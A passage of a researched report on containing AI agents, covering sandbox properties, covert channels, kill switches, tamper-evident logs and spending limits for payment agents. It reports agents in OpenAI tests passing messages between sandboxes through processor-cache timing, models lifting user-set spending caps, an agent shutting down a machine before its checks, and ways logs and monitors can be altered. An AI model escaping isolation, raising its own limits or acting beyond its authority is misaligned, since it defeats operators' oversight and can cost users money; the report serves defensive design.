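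Such narrow channels don't suit agents whose job is to communicate. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and write replies, so it can't be limited to sending a number from 1 to 10. No single organisation controls all the mailboxes and agents involved, so nobody can redesign the channels as OpenAI did. Anthropic met a minor version of this problem after its phishing exercise, when staff shared the successful prompt in Slack and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if anything picked up the prompt. It also warns that hostile text can end up in an agent's long-term memory and reload at every start, so a fresh sandbox doesn't remove it.

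Individually sound sandboxes can also permit harm in combination. Suppose agent A can read a confidential file and edit a shared document, while agent B can read the document and publish web pages. Neither agent can publish the file alone, but A can copy it into the document, which B can then publish. The isolation claim covers each program separately, so for a group, a designer also has to work out what becomes possible when one agent's output is another's input.

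How far a hostile instruction would spread depends on the models as well as the channels. Suppose each affected agent sends the instruction to *c* other agents, and each recipient obeys it and passes it on with probability *q*. Each affected agent then leads to an average of *R* = *cq* more affected agents. The instruction dies out if *R* is below 1 and can keep spreading if *R* is above 1. If *q* is 1%, *R* is 0.2 when each agent writes to 20 others and 2 when each writes to 200. Narrower channels reduce *c*, and training can reduce *q*. OpenAI, for example, is building exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

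Training runs that are meant to be independent need almost nothing from other agents, so a channel between them can probably carry what the work requires without also carrying instructions that the recipient will follow. This is probably not possible for assistants that exchange ordinary prose, where an instruction and a piece of information can look the same. A sandbox around each assistant would still limit the damage, but stopping these instructions from spreading would depend largely on how the models respond to what they read.

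### Channels nobody intended

Agents with no shared files or network connection may still be able to communicate if they run on the same computer. In OpenAI's tests, two agents in separate microVMs on one machine exchanged messages through small differences in timing. According to Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), they used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and in another test a shared storage device. Each agent's activity affected how quickly the hardware responded to the other. These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described.

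According to Huxiu, the agents received hints in most of the tests about where to look or how to encode a message. The results show that such channels exist and that current models can use them, but are weak evidence of how often an agent would find one without hints.

Covert channels are usually slow, which limits how much data they can carry. A channel that reliably carries ten bits a second would need about 25 years to send a gigabyte, but only about 26 seconds to send a 256-bit encryption key.

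An operator can slow the channel further by adding noise, for instance by varying response times at random. If noise flips each signal with probability *e*, information theory gives the capacity per signal as

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

With 40% of the signals flipped, this is about 0.03 bits, so the channel keeps roughly 3% of its capacity. Sending the key now takes about 15 minutes. Capacity reaches zero only when *e* is exactly one half, which makes the received signals random. Varying the response times that much would also slow or disrupt legitimate programs.

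Giving each sandbox its own machine would remove the shared cache, but it would cost far more, and the machines might still share storage or network equipment. To close every such channel, operators would first have to find them all, and as Lampson warned, they can't count on a complete list. A channel may also be faster than tests have shown, since a better encoding might carry more data. OpenAI added monitoring for the channels its agents had found.

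A message passed from one sandbox to another goes no further unless the receiving agent has an outside connection, so strict egress control limits the harm from covert channels even when it can't detect them. But if there is a way out, even a very slow channel can leak a password or key, so keeping those secrets out of the sandbox is more dependable than egress control.

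## The properties a sandbox must have

A sandbox can protect one boundary well and leave another exposed. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an entire agent inside a sandbox. NemoClaw stopped four of five attacks on the host and the agent's own files. But all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and the agent's memory succeeded, because the sandbox isolated the agent from the host machine but did nothing to keep the agent's users apart.

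The word "sandbox" alone is therefore a poor guide to what a product prevents. *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, AI Engineer's guide for software developers, recommends describing a sandbox through enforceable claims, with evidence for each, instead of naming a technology. Thirteen such claims follow, each with an observation that would disprove it.

| Property | Observation that would refute it | Can policy enforcement in cooperative software supply it? |
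|---|---|---|
| **Complete mediation:** every effect outside the sandbox passes an enforcement point | An effect that no enforcement point decided on | Only for actions that arrive as tool calls |
| **Tamper resistance:** code in the sandbox cannot change the enforcement or its rules | Code in the sandbox edits a rule or disables a check | Only if something else separates the engine from the agent's code |
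| **Least authority:** the sandbox permits only what the task needs | The task still works after someone removes a permission | Yes, for tool calls |
| **Default refusal:** an action that no rule covers does not happen | An unlisted action succeeds | Yes, for tool calls |
| **Absence of usable credentials:** the sandbox contains no secret that works elsewhere | A secret copied from the sandbox works on another machine | Partly: the harness can hide secrets from the model, but not from code with the harness's access |
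| **Control of every channel:** information enters and leaves only by listed routes | Marked data turns up outside by an unlisted route | No |
| **Separation between sandboxes:** one sandbox affects another only through listed channels | A marker placed in one sandbox appears in another | No |
| **Resource limits:** total use stays under stated ceilings, however many processes the agent starts | Use passes a ceiling | For tool calls and spending, but not for processor time or memory |
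| **Clean reset:** a new session starts with only the items on a stated list | An unlisted file, process, connection or note survives | Partly: it can filter the agent's memory, but not clear leftover files and processes |
| **Failing closed:** if a check is missing, broken or late, the action does not happen | The action succeeds while the check is off | Only if the harness treats a missing answer as a refusal |
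| **Power to stop and revoke:** within a stated time, an operator can end everything the agent started and cancel its authority | A process still runs, or a service still accepts a token, after that time | No: it can refuse new tool calls, but programs already running continue |
| **Visibility:** every effect and refused attempt leaves a record that the agent cannot secretly alter | An effect without a record, or an unnoticed change to a record | Partly: it can record tool calls in detail, but not protect a log that the agent's code can reach |
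| **Small trusted computing base:** reviewers can list and test everything the other claims depend on | A fault in an unlisted component breaks a claim | Not if the engine shares a process with the agent |

A claim that a sandbox has one of these properties covers every program the agent might run, so a single counterexample refutes it. Cooperative software is better at providing least authority and default refusal than the other properties, because it can take the user and the task into account.

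### Limits on computing, storage and time

An agent can do harm without leaving its sandbox or reading anything secret. AI Engineer gives several examples. An endless loop uses up processor time, and a program that keeps starting copies of itself can exhaust the operating system's supply of process numbers. An agent can also fill the disk. File systems may limit the number of files as well as their total size, so millions of tiny files can block further writing even when plenty of space is left.

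Each resource needs its own limit, and limits that sound alike can restrict different things. A cap of 60 seconds of processor time won't stop a program that mostly waits, since waiting uses almost no processor time, so stopping it takes a limit on elapsed time. A limit on each process is weak if the agent can start more processes, so Linux lets an operator limit the combined use of a whole group of processes.

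Agents that run in parallel create the same problem. At 10 tool calls a minute, one agent can make 600 calls in an hour, and 50 agents can make 30,000. The security company CrowdStrike therefore limits how many of its own agents run at once, as well as their call rates, running time and spending, according to its *Secure Agent Harness Execution*. An action that would exceed a limit fails, and only a person can raise the limit. CrowdStrike also reviews any agent that keeps hitting a limit, since this may mean something has gone wrong.

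Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker. In his example, an agent keeps restarting a program that is failing because of a faulty database elsewhere. Each restart is permitted, but the restarts make the outage worse. His design limits the number of changes to any one object and adds a circuit breaker, which suspends the agent after repeated failures and hands the problem to a person. He has no measurements to support his ranking, but the Azure shutdown and the deleted code branches at Anthropic also happened without an attacker.

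Ceilings do little against a harmful action that the agent needs to take only once. As CrowdStrike puts it, they "bound volume, not intent".

### What survives between sessions

Operators often reuse a sandbox because starting a new one takes time. AI Engineer cites Amazon's documentation for Lambda, a service for running short programs, which says that data in memory, temporary files, open connections and unfinished background work can all survive from one request to the next. Even the reset after a failure doesn't clear the temporary files. These leftovers may be harmless if the next request comes from the same customer, but a different customer's code could read them. AI Engineer recommends using each environment once, or reusing it only for the same customer, unless the operator has shown that every kind of leftover is gone. It lists how to prove this as an open question.

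A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's disk and sometimes its memory, and restoring one is quicker than building a new environment. Pirch and colleagues restored a clean snapshot before each of their tests so that one attack couldn't influence the next. But a snapshot that includes memory also preserves the values from which programs generate random numbers, so two sandboxes started from it might produce the same encryption key unless the operator refreshes those values.

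An agent's memory is meant to survive a sandbox reset, so any hostile text stored there survives too. Anthropic gives the same warning about the user's own folders, the saved state of scheduled agents, and the instruction files that Claude Code reads when it starts. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, a malicious skill could overwrite the memory of all three agents to which the test applied.

Narasimha proposes recording where each memory came from and how far to trust it, keeping different customers' memories apart, and reviewing anything derived from untrusted tool output before the agent stores it. His design also keeps earlier versions of the memory, so an operator can restore the one from before an attack. Restoring works only if the operator can tell when the attack happened, and it discards any useful notes the agent has made since.

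Configuration files are easier to protect because an agent rarely needs to change them. NemoClaw, which builds the configuration into the container's image where the agent can't edit it, resisted the attack that changed OpenClaw's and IronClaw's settings. The design in NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* also replaces the virtual machine's image periodically. This removes anything an intruder has installed in the operating system, though that software can keep running until the next replacement.

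### When a check is unavailable

A sandbox that refuses by default blocks actions its rules don't mention, but it must also fail closed, which means blocking actions when the rules themselves are missing or broken. Otherwise, it can be switched on and still enforce nothing. Microsoft's toolkit allows everything when no policy is loaded. Likewise, according to AI Engineer, the Linux security module AppArmor leaves programs unrestricted if an administrator enables it without loading a profile.

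If a sandbox's configuration fails to load, the simplest remedy is not to run the agent, which is what CrowdStrike does. The company also bans coding shortcuts that make a program crash on an unexpected error, because a crash in the enforcement software could remove the limits without anyone noticing. If nobody answers a request for human approval in time, the system refuses the action.

Failing closed makes the agent less reliable. If each action needs *k* checks, each available a fraction *a* of the time, and outages are independent, the agent can act only *a*ᵏ of the time. With five checks that each work 99.9% of the time, the agent can act about 99.5% of the time and is blocked for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. An operator under pressure may be tempted to let the agent continue through an outage, as some of the platforms Waldrep described already do.

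Refusal can also leave a job half done. If a check fails after an agent has shut down an old server, the agent can't start the replacement. Failing closed prevents an unchecked action, but someone still has to restore the system.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Ending the agent's main process may not end the programs it started. AI Engineer points out that the service manager on many Linux systems can stop either the whole group of processes or only one, depending on its settings. Shutting down the virtual machine ends those programs, but it doesn't cancel requests that other services have already accepted.

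An operator may not know whether such a request succeeded. Suppose an agent asks an outside service to change a record, and the service makes the change but its reply gets lost. The agent stops waiting, and the operator shuts it down. Sending the request again could make the change twice. AI Engineer recommends giving each operation its own identifier, so that the operator can ask the service what happened before trying again. The service has to support looking up operations this way. Reversing the change is a new operation that can also fail.

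Narasimha describes a kill switch that, in one rehearsed action, revokes the agent's identity, shuts the agent down, cuts its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway that handles its tool calls. In his design, the agent can change things only through services that check its identity, so revoking that identity should stop further changes even if the agent's program keeps running. This depends on complete mediation, because an agent that has found another route or another credential can keep making changes.

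NVIDIA's kill switch stops the virtual machine and ends its login session, and administrators can separately revoke the affected user's right to log in. Revoking the login disrupts more unrelated work than revoking a session token like Cowork's, but it helps when nobody knows which credentials the agent has obtained.

Waiting for a credential to expire is less dependable. AI Engineer cites a case from the documentation of Vault, a program that issues and stores secrets. A temporary database credential had expired, but Vault couldn't revoke it because the database was unreachable. The issuer's records therefore can't confirm that a credential has stopped working, and an operator needs that confirmation from the service that accepts the credential.

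The speed of the response also matters. An agent that makes two requests a second will make another 600 if the operator takes five minutes to respond. CoSAI recommends circuit breakers that automatically suspend an agent when its access pattern looks abnormal. They react faster than a person can, though a false alarm will interrupt legitimate work.

### Records the agent cannot alter

Someone investigating an incident needs to know that the agent, or an attacker controlling it, hasn't edited the evidence. Pirch and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied kept a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool could overwrite. Their log-tampering test succeeded against three of the four.

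CoSAI distinguishes a tamper-resistant log from a tamper-evident one. A log is tamper-resistant if it only accepts new entries and the agent has no permission to change old ones, but readers still have to trust whoever stores it. With a tamper-evident log, they can detect changes for themselves. One common method uses a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record, its fingerprint is

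*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Because each fingerprint depends on the previous one, changing the fifth record changes the fifth fingerprint and all the later ones. Someone who controls the entire log could still edit a record and recompute the fingerprints from there on, so a copy of a recent fingerprint has to be kept somewhere they can't reach. They could still delete records added after that copy without being noticed. CrowdStrike links its records this way and keeps them in a supervisor program outside the agent's sandbox.

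An unaltered log may still be incomplete. AI Engineer notes that Docker's network log for its sandboxes leaves out decisions about file access. Even a complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. CoSAI reports that Anthropic discovered several incidents only when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 past evaluation runs. The affected organisations hadn't noticed the activity either. CoSAI therefore wants containment to "fail loudly", with alerts for blocked connections, repeated violations and any attempt to change the sandbox's settings. Even a blocked attempt, which does no damage, may be the first sign that an agent is testing its limits.

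### Isolation against visibility

A stronger sandbox boundary often leaves less activity visible from outside. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Anthropic reports that Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single opaque process, because individual requests to open files and start programs inside it don't go through the host's kernel. Requests from a process sandbox do, so security software can observe them.

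The same conflict affects Narasimha's design, which runs generated code in gVisor or a lightweight virtual machine and relies on a kernel detector to kill any program that opens a forbidden credential file. A detector in the host's kernel generally can't observe files being opened inside a virtual machine, so it would have to run inside the virtual machine or receive reports from there.

NVIDIA installs endpoint detection software inside the virtual machine. The software can monitor files and programs in real time, which Anthropic's exported event logs don't allow. But code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel may be able to disable the software or feed it false information. NVIDIA therefore also collects records outside the virtual machine, where unusual network traffic or unexpected requests to start or stop machines may still reveal an intrusion.

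How much this conflict matters depends on what the records are for. To protect other systems, a company mostly needs to see what crosses the boundary, and proxies outside the virtual machine can record this without weakening its isolation. To find out why an agent deleted a user's files, or to meet a legal duty to monitor every work computer, the company also needs records from inside the virtual machine.

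### How the published requirements compare

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no finished list for agents yet. It is preparing control overlays, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of security controls adapted from a general catalogue. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents are still proposals. By October 2026, the project had posted a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.)

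*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives more concrete advice. It is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The technical controls include least authority, single-use infrastructure, a strict network allowlist, limits on how an agent could persist, and a way to stop it quickly. The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes. Their definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed, so it excludes harm caused mainly by prompt injection, but most of the recommended controls would help in either case.

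OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, approaches the subject through threats. Narasimha aligns his ten threats with OWASP's work on agents, and many of them correspond to a property in the table. For example, memory poisoning calls for a clean reset, and runaway actions call for resource limits. However, a boundary can have every property in the table and still allow an agent to misuse a permitted tool.

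These sources mostly agree on narrow authority, restricted network access and enforcement that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in August, as Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports. Four of the more detailed lists differ on the remaining properties:

| Property | CoSAI | CrowdStrike | Pirch and colleagues | Narasimha |
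|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | Partly: limits on each grant of authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clean reset | No | Partly: can restore the virtual machine | Partly: checks on what enters memory | Yes |
| Failing closed | Partly: for authority passed between agents | Yes | No | Partly: for changes to the server cluster |
| Stopping and revoking | Partly: circuit breakers and automatic revocation | Partly: time limits and revocable credentials | No | Yes |
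| Records the agent cannot alter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small trusted computing base | Partly: the least possible code exposed to attack | No | Yes | No |

Some of the gaps reflect each list's purpose. Pirch and colleagues were adapting protections from operating systems, so they concentrated on keeping users, tools and data apart. CoSAI adds that an agent must not delegate more authority than it has, and that operators should test the sandbox's limits before each run.

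CrowdStrike has the most detailed set of limits and reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped. The company did this testing itself, and it says some of its seven layers may be inactive in a given experiment. It calls the layers independent, but the container controls and the process sandbox share the kernel inside the virtual machine, so they have the same weakness as OpenShell's layers.

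Adding layers also conflicts with keeping the trusted computing base small. Every gateway, proxy and policy engine may contain flaws, and Narasimha counts these among the risks that remain in his design. But a small program isn't necessarily secure. Nanobot, the smallest agent that Pirch and colleagues tested, has a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code, yet 7 of the 15 attacks that applied to Nanobot succeeded. Its size makes it easier to review, but its developers never built any separation between users for reviewers to test.

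## Agents that control money or other resources

An agent whose owner has authorised it to make payments can pay the wrong person even if its virtual machine is secure, its traffic goes only to an approved server, and the card number never enters the sandbox. Payments are meant to take effect outside the sandbox, so the damage depends on how much the agent may pay, to whom and how often, and on who enforces those limits.

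Payments can also be hard to undo. A cardholder can dispute some charges, but a transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, is usually final. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) point out in *Agent Money Benchmark* that an agent that corrects its work after such a payment settles "leaves the transfer in place".

Agents that control money have already lost large sums. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent a stranger all of its roughly 52 million crypto tokens, apparently by mistake. The stranger had asked for about $320, and the agent's operator estimated that the tokens were worth about $450,000. In another case, an attacker got Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet, to send tokens worth about $150,000. An enforced cap of $1,000 per payment would have stopped both transfers without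 anyone having to determine whether the agent had made a mistake or been deceived.

### Reaching an account and having authority over it

CoSAI's distinction between reaching a resource and having authority over it matters most when the resource is money. No isolation boundary would have stopped the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, and none would stop an agent with access to a bank account from paying the wrong person.

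To limit authority, CoSAI wants everything an agent does tied to a principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for), an action, a resource and a condition. For a payment, these might be Maria, a transfer, her household account, and a requirement that the money go to her electricity company and not exceed $200. A network allowlist can control only whether the agent may contact Maria's bank. Once connected, the agent could pay anyone from any account that its credential covers.

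CoSAI's rule that an agent must not delegate more authority than it has can rule out a delegation altogether. If an agent with a $200 allowance asks a second agent to spend $50 of it, but the payment service can only issue credentials for the whole allowance, the delegation should fail.

### Where a spending limit can sit

The same limit of $200 a day can sit in several places, and each needs somebody different to cooperate.

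| Where the limit sits | What it can stop | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Payments that arrive as checked tool calls | The harness's, and that of any code the agent can run |
| A separate signing service | Payments that need its signature | The service's operator, and an account that accepts no other signature |
| The bank or card issuer | Payments from that account or card | The bank's or issuer's |
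| A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain | Transfers of the funds it controls | The computers that run the blockchain, and anyone able to change the contract |
| The cloud provider | New machines or storage above a quota | The provider's |

Only the first kind of limit needs the agent's own code to cooperate. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. Limits there are harder to avoid, much as a proxy on the only route out is harder to avoid than a check in the harness.

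However, a limit enforced by the card issuer is usually based on less information than one enforced by the harness. The harness may have a record that the user wanted running shoes in size 9, while the issuer gets little more than the shop's name and the total. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A sensible arrangement therefore has the harness check the purpose of a payment and the issuer cap the amount.

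### A worked example

Suppose an account holds $10,000 and the card issuer enforces a limit of $200 per calendar day. An attacker takes control of the agent, and the owner stops the misuse after 48 hours. If the misuse starts at 6 p.m. on Monday and ends at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, it spans three calendar days, so the loss is at most 3 × $200 = $600.

In general, with a balance *A*, a daily limit *L* and misuse lasting *T* hours,

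loss ≤ min(*A*, *L* × (⌈*T*/24⌉ + 1)),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If nobody notices for a week, the bound rises to $1,600. A limit on any rolling 24-hour period would be slightly tighter than one on calendar days, and would hold the 48-hour loss to $400.

If the same limit is enforced only by software that the agent's code can bypass, the maximum loss is the whole $10,000 balance. Stopping the misuse sooner doesn't lower that maximum, because the first payment could empty the account. The software limit may still prevent most accidents, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller worst-case loss.

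The $600 figure holds only if every way of taking money out of the account counts toward a single limit. A cap on card payments doesn't limit bank transfers, and separate limits for each seller add up. An agent that may spend $200 a day with each of ten sellers may spend $2,000 a day in total, and each added seller raises that total by another $200. Under the agent spending rules documented by the payments company Dakota, anyone who adds a payee must also set an overall ceiling. Removing a payee is always allowed because it can only reduce what the agent may spend.

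Simultaneous requests can also push an agent past a limit on its total spending. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a separate service for approving payments, gives the example of an agent with $5,000 left of its monthly allowance when two requests for $4,000 each arrive at once. If the service checked both against the same balance before recording either, both would pass and the agent would overspend by $3,000. The proposed service reserves the money in a single ledger as part of the check, so the first request leaves only $1,000 for the second. A person can still approve the second payment, but that approval covers only that transaction and doesn't raise the agent's allowance.

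Finally, the agent must not be able to raise its own spending limit. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of the ten frontier models they tested lifted caps users had set, in a setting where the user was not the only one who could approve the change. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires a biometric check on the owner's own device before a spending limit can be raised.

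### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns the user's limits into a signed document that other companies can check. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure login. A FIDO group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for payment specifications, so it is not yet a finished industry standard.

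AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out what happens when the user isn't there to approve the final purchase:

1. The shopping agent drafts the limits for the task.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the limits to the user. The user's approval produces an open mandate, which contains the agent's public key so that another agent can't use it.
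3. The agent chooses a purchase, and the merchant signs the exact basket and price.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that purchase.
5. The credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, checks the closed mandate against the user's limits and then releases a payment credential. The merchant separately checks the basket.
6. The parties issue signed receipts.

The limits can cover the size of each payment, the total budget, the permitted sellers, the dates and the number of repeat purchases. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one named merchant within an hour, and the agent spends $199.

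A signature alone can't enforce a total budget. If the budget is *B* and the agent has already spent *S*, a new payment of *a* may go through only if *S* + *a* ≤ *B*. The signed document doesn't change as the agent spends, so whoever checks it has to keep a record of *S*.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires the other companies to do their checks in deterministic code. It still relies on the agent for one safeguard, which is meant to prevent several purchases under one permission. After presenting an open mandate, a shopping agent must not present another until it has received a rejection. A compromised agent might ignore that rule, so the companies that verify mandates need their own records of earlier use. AP2 requires these records for budgets and repeat purchases.

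Much depends on the agent's judgement. The agent drafts the limits, so if the user asked for shoes under $100 and the draft allows $1,000, only the user can catch the mistake, at the approval screen. The agent also chooses what to buy within the limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but someone has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of acceptable seats. A merchant unsure whether it can meet the request may require the user to come back and confirm.

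If a purchase goes wrong, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user and each company were shown. Google and Mastercard developed a companion standard, Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says it covers how to represent and verify the user's consent as evidence. But this evidence doesn't determine who pays, and AP2 leaves others to handle disputes. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that the records don't help a user whose agent buys something the user didn't approve. Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) reports that legal protection is also unclear.

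### Agent tokens and ChatGPT Wallet

Card networks have instead adapted the cards people already own. Visa issues a substitute for the card number, called a token, that is specific to one agent. The agent's provider has to register with Visa, and Visa checks the agent's digital signature when the agent requests payment credentials. The user confirms the purchase instruction with a passkey, a login method tied to the user's device. The agent can then pay through a merchant's ordinary checkout.

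Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of a user who wants a particular pair of shoes for no more than $100, and says the network compares each purchase an agent makes with the user's rules in real time. Visa can enforce this limit without the agent's cooperation. Checking that the agent picked the right shoes is much harder than checking the amount, because a card payment normally includes the merchant's name and a total but no description of the goods.

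OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, now make purchases with tokens of this kind. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced the service, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. The Dot can therefore use the card without ever getting its real details.

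At launch, the wallet was open only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. For now, the main safeguard is the user's attention when approving purchases. Reviewing a basket and a total is easier than working out what a shell command will do, so users may catch more mistakes than the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. They would probably still become less attentive if a Dot asked for approval dozens of times a day.

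Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, and Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too. Fraud systems can also wrongly flag a legitimate agent's order as fraudulent and cancel it.

OpenAI says the wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. The user can return a defective item whether they or the agent ordered it. A dispute seems less likely to succeed if the item works but the agent chose the wrong one and the user approved it in a hurry.

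### Smart contracts and secure hardware

Whoever has the private key to an ordinary crypto wallet can spend everything in it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* calls this a poor fit for autonomous agents and favours programmable accounts, in which the owner gives the agent a limited key. The account can then enforce a spending cap, an expiry time and a list of approved recipients, and the owner can revoke the agent's key without moving the money. Code that stole the agent's key could spend only what the limits still allowed.

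The survey *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026) distinguishes three places where a blockchain system can enforce such authority. A contract can let the agent call only certain functions. The owner can grant an allowance that caps how many tokens the agent may transfer. Or a programmable wallet can run checks before each payment, including limits on the rate and running total of payments. An allowance is simpler, but a programmable wallet lets the owner specify more of what they want.

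These limits hold without the cooperation of the agent or any bank. But there may be nobody to turn to for help when something goes wrong, and an error in the contract can expose all the funds it controls. The contract also works only with facts it can check, such as the amount, the recipient and the time. It generally can't check whether the seller delivered the goods or the price was fair. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* assigns those judgements to softer controls, such as alerts for unusual activity and referral to a person.

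A hardware security module is a device that signs messages without releasing the key, so nobody can copy the key and use it elsewhere. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that such modules limit exposure but add a delay that may not suit high-frequency trading. By itself, the device does not limit spending, since it will sign a payment of any size if an authorised program requests it. To set a limit, an operator has to put the rule inside the device or in a separate service that is the only program allowed to use the device.

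### Bad purchases within the limit

An agent can stay under every spending cap and still waste its owner's money. Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 80 purchasing tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The payments were real, settled on a blockchain, and ranged from fractions of a cent to a few cents. The three best models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) each failed one task and made no payment or budget errors. Others did much worse. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the models paid again in 52 of 108 cases. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the seller's listed price.

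Models from the same company could behave in opposite ways. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests for a repeat payment, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. In one task, the budget was $0.024 and each model had already spent $0.012. Sonnet paid the same seller another $0.001 for a document it had already bought, finished at $0.013 and failed. Opus bought the document from a different seller for $0.010, finished at $0.022 and passed. A lower budget could not have stopped Sonnet without also stopping Opus, because Sonnet spent less. Sonnet arguably got the better deal, but an agent that reliably pays twice is an easy target for dishonest sellers.

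Dishonest sellers succeeded 141 times, 112 of them through repeat charges or inflated prices. Ordinary code could catch many of these charges by comparing each request with past receipts and the price list before payment, as Chen and colleagues recommend. The test is limited because each model attempted each task only once, and because the researchers' company, BlockRun, operates the gateway they used to run the models.

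Other bad payments can pass even a careful comparison with what the owner approved. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a company that authorises payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The company also approves an alternative recipient for each payment, but lets the agent switch the recipient of at most one. It later decides to switch the recipient of the 12-unit payment. Until the payment service can verify that decision, all eight possible payments carry valid signatures, and a compromised agent can mix original and alternative payments.

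One possible safeguard is to cap the total amount that goes to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12, or the legitimate switch would fail. But the agent could then send the 12 to the old recipient and redirect all three payments of 4, so that all 24 units go to the wrong people. Limiting the agent to one switch is better, but the agent can still send the 12 to the old recipient and redirect one payment of 4, so that 16 units go to the wrong people.

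With the same information, no rule can improve on 16 without blocking some approved plan. Sending the 12 to its original recipient and switching one of the 4s is itself an approved plan, so the service has to allow it. More generally, if *T* is the set of payments in the plan the company really chose, and *T*′ is any other approved plan, the service can't rule out a loss of

Σ *w*(*e*), over all payments *e* in *T*′ but not in *T*,

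where *w*(*e*) is the amount of the payment.

The better rule's benefit depends on the payments. Compared with an amount cap, counting switches reduced the worst-case total of wrong payments by 16–17% on one set of simulated bank transactions, but by only 2.7% on another set of test cases. Waiting helps more, because the risk in this model falls to zero if every payment can be held until the service verifies the current plan. A company that can accept a short delay on large payments gains more from the delay than from a better cap.

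### Computing and infrastructure

An agent with access to a cloud account can also spend money by starting machines. The usual limit is a quota, a provider-enforced cap on how much of a resource an account can use at once. With a quota of 20 machines at $3 an hour each, 48 hours of misuse costs at most 20 × $3 × 48 = $2,880. The machines keep costing money after the agent stops, so the calculation must include the time until someone shuts down the last one.

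A quota works only if the provider enforces it and the agent can't request a higher one. A budget alert is weaker because it only notifies the owner that spending has passed some level. Quotas also don't stop an agent from deleting a database or shutting down a server, since these actions use no quota and may free some up.

For such changes, Microsoft wants to judge each action by its operation, its target and the evidence behind it. It developed the approach for Azure SRE Agent, which had once shut down a virtual machine before completing its safety checks. Microsoft argues that "no policy can classify these from the command alone", because the same command can be routine in one case and catastrophic in another.

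| What the reviewer weighs | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Restarting a machine | Shutting it down and giving up its hardware |
| Target | A disposable test machine | A machine that a live service depends on |
| Evidence | Proof that the machine has stopped responding | A check that is missing, or that the model made up |

A reviewer outside the agent's reasoning loop would score each action on all three. Low-risk actions with up-to-date evidence would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person. Microsoft wants this because its agent can make hundreds of tool calls during one incident. The agent saves little work if a person has to approve every call, but if the person approves only the overall plan, the calls that follow run unchecked.

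Microsoft is still building this reviewer. Weighing evidence takes judgement, so the reviewer will sometimes be wrong, as the model that reviews commands in Claude Code sometimes is. It also has to cover every way an agent could achieve the same effect. Microsoft keeps human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

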